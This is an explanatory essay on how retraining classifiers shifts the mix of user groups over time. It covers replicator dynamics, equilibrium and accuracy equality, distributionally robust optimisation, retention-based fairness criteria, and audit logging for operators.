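All groups share one classifier, so each group's fitness depends on everybody's shares.

A simple account of user behaviour gives an equation for how the shares change. Suppose each user gets λ predictions a day, invites a friend from the same group with probability α after each accurate one, and leaves with probability β per prediction, accurate or not. Group k then grows at the rate λ(α × acc_k − β). Its share grows at that rate minus the average rate for all users, so β cancels. With time measured in units of 1/(λα), the result is the replicator equation:

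rate of change of p_k = p_k × (F_k − mean fitness)

The mean is the average of the groups' fitnesses, weighted by their shares. If two groups have shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and accuracies of 0.97 and 0.78, the mean is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.913. The first group's share grows by 0.7 × (0.97 − 0.913) ≈ 0.04 per unit of time, and the second group's falls at the same rate. If users get three predictions a day and one accurate prediction in a hundred leads to an invitation, a unit of time is about 33 days, so the first group gains about 0.12 percentage points a day.

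For simulations, Saig and Rosenfeld use discrete steps:

new share = old share × (F_k + 1) / (mean fitness + 1)

One step takes the first group from 0.700 to 0.721. The replicator equation can arise, at least approximately, when content creators copy more successful rivals or when a firm moves its advertising budget towards the campaigns that pay best.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

A Nash equilibrium of this game is a population state p* at which every group still present has the highest fitness of all the groups, including those that have disappeared. Any two groups j and k that are still present therefore have equal fitness, F_j(p*) = F_k(p*). Fitness is expected accuracy, so every Nash equilibrium satisfies accuracy equality in expectation among the groups still present.

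Accuracy can become equal across groups without anyone imposing fairness, but the guarantee covers only the groups still present. If only one group remains, the criterion holds trivially because there is no other group to compare it with. A speech service that had driven away every non-native speaker could meet the criterion this way. Saig and Rosenfeld ask whether a system might look fair today because some groups left long ago.

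The converse, that equal accuracies imply an equilibrium, holds only if every group is present, because then all groups tie for the highest fitness. If a group is missing, the classifier might be more accurate for that group than for the groups that stayed. If a few of its members then joined, the group would grow and the mix of users would change.

Groups may also differ in how much accuracy they need. Suppose group k grows only if its accuracy exceeds a minimum b_k, so that its fitness is acc_k − b_k. At equilibrium, acc_k − b_k is then equal across groups. In the running example, suppose the first group has good alternatives and needs an accuracy of 0.90, while the second has few and needs only 0.60. Their fitnesses are 0.07 and 0.18, so the first group's share shrinks even though its predictions are far more accurate. The first group's accuracy must be 30 points higher than the second's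 for the two to coexist at equilibrium. The group with fewer alternatives would then get worse predictions, and an observer could not detect this from the user numbers.

### Why ideal retraining leaves one group

If the operator trains the classifier only once, each group's accuracy stays constant and the group with the highest accuracy eventually makes up nearly all of the users. With accuracies of 0.97 and 0.78, the first group's share of users rises from 70 to 99 percent in 37 of the steps above. Overall accuracy rises from 0.913 to 0.968, although the classifier has not changed. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would think that the service was improving.

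Retraining seems the obvious remedy, but Saig and Rosenfeld prove that ideal retraining also tends to leave one group. Ideal here means that the operator always deploys the available classifier with the highest overall accuracy for the current mix. For two groups, let p be the first group's share and let f(p) be that highest accuracy:

f(p) = maximum over h of [p × acc₁(h) + (1 − p) × acc₂(h)]

1. For any one classifier, overall accuracy is a straight line in p, with slope acc₁ − acc₂.
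2. f is the upper edge of all these lines, so it is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as p increases.
3. The slope of f at p is the accuracy gap of the classifier deployed there.
4. Where the two groups have equal accuracy, the slope is zero, so f is at its lowest point.
5. If the first group's share rises slightly from there, the slope becomes positive. The first group now gets more accurate predictions and grows further. If its share falls slightly, the second group grows instead.

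With ideal retraining, overall accuracy is lowest at the mix of users where both groups are served equally well, and any small disturbance moves the population away from that mix. The same argument works for more than two groups.

Suppose the operator can choose between two classifiers, one with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.70 for the two groups and one with 0.70 and 0.95. If the first group makes up 51% of users and the second 49%, the first classifier is slightly more accurate overall, at 0.8275 against 0.8225. The operator deploys it, the first group grows, and every later round of training selects the same classifier. Overall accuracy climbs towards 0.95 as the second group disappears.

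The argument works only if f has no flat stretch. If a third classifier has an accuracy of 0.85 for both groups, it is the best choice whenever the first group's share is between 0.4 and 0.6, and f is flat over that range. Neither group then grows at the other's expense, so a small disturbance in the middle of the range has no further effect. Saig and Rosenfeld's proof treats flat stretches as impossible when each group has a different best classifier, but this example has both. A flat stretch is unlikely in practice, however, because it requires a classifier to be exactly as accurate for one group as for the other. Saig and Rosenfeld do allow for another exception, in which groups can survive together because they share the same best classifier and it is equally accurate for each of them.

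Retraining may also have no effect. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that if a model can fit every combination of inputs separately, changing how often each combination occurs doesn't change the best model, provided none disappears completely. For two groups, this applies when people with the same inputs have the same chance of a positive label whichever group they belong to. With unlimited data, the classifier is then the same for every mix of the groups, so retraining gives the same outcome as training once. The mix can affect the classifier only when no single classifier is best for both groups.

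These results all describe where the population ends up if the process runs forever. They don't show how quickly it gets there, and a service may change its product many times before a group comes close to disappearing.

### How imperfect training can keep several groups

Real training falls short of the ideal, and Saig and Rosenfeld show that its flaws can allow groups to coexist, constructing an example for each of three flaws.

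The first example uses a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier whose surrogate loss penalises examples according to how far they are on the wrong side of the boundary or how close they come to it. With strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps the model simple), the boundary tends to shift into the rarer class and misclassify some of its members. Group A has mostly negative labels and group B mostly positive ones, so when the groups are the same size, the two biases cancel and both groups are classified perfectly. If A grows, negatives become more common and the boundary moves into the positives. A's few positives lie close to the boundary, while most of B's lie far from it, so A loses more accuracy than B and shrinks back.

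The strength of the regularisation determines which mixes are stable. At the weakest of three settings, only single-group populations were stable, and at the middle setting, only the equal mix was stable. At the strongest, both single-group populations and the equal mix were stable, with tipping points near shares of 20 and 80 percent, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. Developers usually tune this setting for accuracy without considering that it might determine which users stay.

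The second flaw is memorisation. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example, even if that label is wrong. In group A, 80 percent of people belong to a positive cluster in which a fifth of the labels are wrong, and the rest belong to a negative cluster with clean labels. Group B is the mirror image. Each group therefore supplies clean examples of the cluster that is noisy in the other. Saig and Rosenfeld's formulas give these accuracies for one neighbour and for a majority vote of three:

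| Training data | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A, one neighbour | 0.744 | 0.800 |
| Equal mix, one neighbour | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Only A, three neighbours | 0.790 | 0.819 |
| Equal mix, three neighbours | 0.793 | 0.793 |

When only A is present, the classifier would be more accurate for newcomers from B than for A, so B can always return. Equal accuracy holds trivially in this case because there is only one group, but there is no equilibrium. A stable mix does not prove that the groups benefit from each other. With one neighbour, the equal mix is stable even though the classifier is less accurate for both groups than it would be for each alone. With three neighbours, both groups gain, but only by 0.3 percentage points.

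The flaw in the third example is a shortage of data. Each group has one class spread over a wide range and one concentrated at a point next to the boundary, and the two groups are again mirror images. A classifier trained on n examples from one group has an expected error of at least 1/(8n), because it has few examples near the boundary on the spread-out side. With an equal mix, the other group supplies those examples, and the error is at most 2 × 0.75ⁿ. For 40 examples, the error is at least 0.3 percent when the classifier trains on one group and at most 0.002 percent when it trains on both. Both groups benefit from the equal mix, but it is an unstable equilibrium, so a disturbance could drive one of them out.

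### Two experiments with images

Saig and Rosenfeld also trained neural networks on real images while simulating the users. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, and made the original images one group and their mirror images the other. The network was 92.6 percent accurate when trained for a single group. With an equal mix it reached 93.5 percent for both groups, presumably because each group's images helped the network to recognise the other's. Despite this higher accuracy, only the single-group populations were stable.

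The other experiment used MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. One group had four times as many examples of each even digit as the other, and a quarter as many of each odd digit. In each group, a fifth of the labels on the more common digits were wrong. The network memorised nearly all of its training labels, reaching 98.7 percent accuracy on them. Here the groups did coexist stably, with a test accuracy of 80.4 percent. A classifier that recognised every digit correctly would score 84 percent against the noisy labels.

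The margins of error were 0.1 to 0.2 points, over 20 repetitions for CIFAR-10 and 50 for MNIST, so the accuracies are reliable. But no real user joined or left, and the MNIST noise was designed to make the groups complement each other. The experiments show that coexistence can occur with ordinary neural networks, but they don't measure how often it does.

To hold an unstable mix p* in place, Saig and Rosenfeld propose that the operator train as if the mix were 2p* − p. If the target is 50 to 50 and the current mix is 60 to 40, training treats it as 40 to 60. This favours the group that has been shrinking, so the population moves back towards the target. The operator can do this by weighting each example from group k by

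w_k = (2p*_k − p_k) / p_k

Their paper has this fraction upside down. The correct weights are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and multiplying them by the current shares gives 0.4 and 0.6, as intended. Implementing the printed formula would instead give the first group 77 percent of the influence on training and speed up its takeover.

In a simulation with the CIFAR-10 figures, the method reached the equal mix, where both groups have their highest accuracy. With ideal retraining, the operator would instead hold the population at the mix with the lowest overall accuracy. The weights also become negative if a group's share exceeds twice its target, so the method cannot recover from every starting point. Whether to use the method depends on the service. Saig and Rosenfeld suggest that a recommendation platform may want a diverse audience, whereas a market with competing video formats may do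 better if everyone settles on one.

### When new users keep arriving

The replicator equation has no new users who join regardless of how well the service works. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, include them:

users next round = users now × retention rate + new arrivals

If the retention rate equals the group's accuracy, the number of users settles when departures match arrivals, which gives

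users = new arrivals / error rate

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join a service every round, users leave when it misclassifies them, and the error rates settle at 5 and 10 percent. The service then stays at 20,000 users from the first group and 10,000 from the second, despite a five-point accuracy gap. An operator therefore can't infer equal accuracy from a stable mix of users. That inference works in Saig and Rosenfeld's model only because nobody arrives for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

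A fair starting point may not last either. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, everyone in one group has the value −1 and everyone in the other has 1. The service predicts one number for all users, and each user's loss is the squared distance between that number and their value. When the groups are equal in size, the best prediction is 0 and everybody's loss is 1. A user with loss x stays with probability e^(−x). If one group's share rises to 51 percent, the prediction moves towards that group, its losses fall, and more of its members stay. Its share in the next round is about 51.1 percent, because a small deviation from equal shares grows by a factor of 3/e ≈ 1.10 each round. If retention depended less on the loss, new arrivals would restore the balance. For example, if the retention rate were 0.5 at equal shares and changed by only 0.1 per unit of loss, a small deviation would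 shrink to 0.7 of its size each round.

The same pattern appeared in a simulated classification task. A linear classifier began with high accuracy for two equally large groups, each with 1,000 arrivals per round. Random fluctuations then upset the balance between the groups, and in most runs one group was losing accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation as a remedy. It minimises the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data within a set distance of the original. In effect, it ignores examples with small losses and gives extra weight to those with large ones. Its aim is much the same as that of minimax training, but it requires only a lower limit on the smallest group's share, not group labels. In the simulation, accuracy stayed at about 0.8. However, the method can also give extra weight to mislabelled records,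 as if they came from a badly served minority, and Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions.

They also built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and in Standard American English, and had 1,000 online workers copy tweets with them. For African-American English, the robust method raised the share who said they would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. If the same number of new users arrived each round, that increase would double the eventual number of users, from 3.3 to 6.7 times the arrivals per round. But the workers were assigned a dialect they may not have spoken, and the later rounds were simulated from what they said they would do, which may differ from what they would have done.

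### Choosing a criterion that matches why people leave

In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) use the same equation for user numbers to compare fairness criteria. Their classifier applies a threshold to a single feature and minimises total errors subject to one of four criteria: the same threshold for both groups, demographic parity, equal false positive rates, or equal accuracy, which they call equalised loss.

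If people leave because of errors, every criterion except equal accuracy can make an imbalance in group sizes grow. The larger group has more influence on total errors, so as its share of users rises, the thresholds move closer to its best threshold. Its error rate then falls and the other group's rises, which increases the larger group's share further. Under equal accuracy, both groups leave at the same rate, so each group's share of users approaches its share of new arrivals. Zhang and colleagues found the same difference in simulations, including some based on the Adult income data.

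The paper warns that the disadvantaged group may eventually vanish. Under its equation, this can't happen while arrivals are constant, because each round brings new members of both groups. A group can still become a very small share of the population if the other group's retention rate is close to 100 percent.

This is probably the best argument for equal accuracy in a service that retrains, but it depends on why people leave. Loan applicants may care whether they are approved, not whether the prediction was right. Suppose a perfect classifier approves 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, and only approved applicants return. With 1,000 new applicants from each group per round, the groups settle at 1,000 / 0.4 = 2,500 and 1,000 / 0.8 = 1,250 users. The first group is twice as large even though accuracy is 100 percent in both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the criterion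 should equalise whatever causes users to leave, and they offer a method for finding such a criterion when the operator has a model of user behaviour.

An operator can also keep the shares steady by levelling down. In the example with 20,000 and 10,000 users, the operator could equalise accuracy by raising the first group's error rate from 5 to 10 percent. Both groups would then settle at 10,000 users, and their shares would match the arrivals again. But the service would have lost 10,000 users, and the second group would have gained nothing.

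Recommendation services can produce a similar imbalance without making errors in the usual sense. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a platform on which people who receive no recommendations leave. The platform starts with two groups of nearly equal size and settles at a stable mix in which one group may be only a small fraction of users. An operator who checked the records at that point would see no change and might take the imbalance for a natural feature of the platform's market.

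### People the service never sees

Some people never use a platform because a competitor already serves them. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) model several platforms that each train on their own users. Each person chooses their favourite platform with probability τ and otherwise the one that predicts best for them. As a platform adapts to its existing users, it becomes less attractive to everyone else, so it never gets the data needed to serve them. Narang and colleagues prove that when τ is at least one half, there are markets in which a platform ends up with low losses on its own users and arbitrarily high losses on the whole population, even though a single model would serve everyone well.

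A test on the platform's own users cannot detect this. To learn about people who don't use the platform, Narang and colleagues propose that it query its competitors' models and train partly on their predictions. They prove that this limits the loss on the whole population if the queried models are good enough, for instance when they include a known market leader's. For an audit, a direct sample of non-users with verified labels is better, because a competitor's predictions can be wrong. Such a sample also shows how the classifier would treat groups missing from the current users, which equal accuracy among those users does not show.

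### What to log

An operator should log arrivals and departures separately for each group, because equal numbers of each leave the shares unchanged. It should also keep the predictions and outcomes of people who leave. Here is an invented log for one quarter:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users at the start | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Arrivals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Departures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Departure rate | 10% | 25% |
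| Accuracy for those who stayed | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy for those who left | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy for everyone present at the start | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The shares are the same at the end of the quarter as at the start. Accuracy appears to be two points higher for group 2 among the people who stayed, but it is three points lower for group 2 among everyone who was there at the start. The difference comes from the people who left, and a test on current users excludes them. The departure rates already suggest a problem, and the accuracy for those who left suggests its cause.

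The operator should also test each new classifier on two sets of people that don't change with the user base: a fixed panel from every group, and former users whose cases were stored. The former users' cases show whether retraining has fixed or worsened the errors that may have driven them away. Stored cases grow old, so the operator needs to refresh the panel from time to time and report results for the old and new panels side by side. Outcomes that became known only after someone left will often be missing, as they are for rejected loan applicants.

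A user's departure doesn't by itself show that inaccurate predictions caused it. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study systems whose data change partly because of the model and partly for outside reasons, such as a price rise or a new competitor. The operator can estimate how strongly departures depend on accuracy in each group by recording the model's recent errors for each person and whether that person left. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (2025) estimates this relationship by regression on interaction data, though it tested the method on simulated population changes. If the relationship differs between groups, equal accuracy won't produce equal departure rates.

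A copy of the system that never retrains can show how much retraining itself contributes. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) uses such a control in a simulation of recommendations for places to visit. Applied to an accuracy gap, its calculation would be

share due to retraining = (gap with retraining − gap without) / gap with retraining

If the gap is six points with retraining and four in the control, retraining accounts for two of those six points. In a live service, the operator would assign new users at random to the two versions and keep the control users' data out of the other version's training. Both gaps should cover everyone assigned at the start, including those who have since left. Otherwise, the version that drives away more of its badly served users could appear to have the smaller gap.
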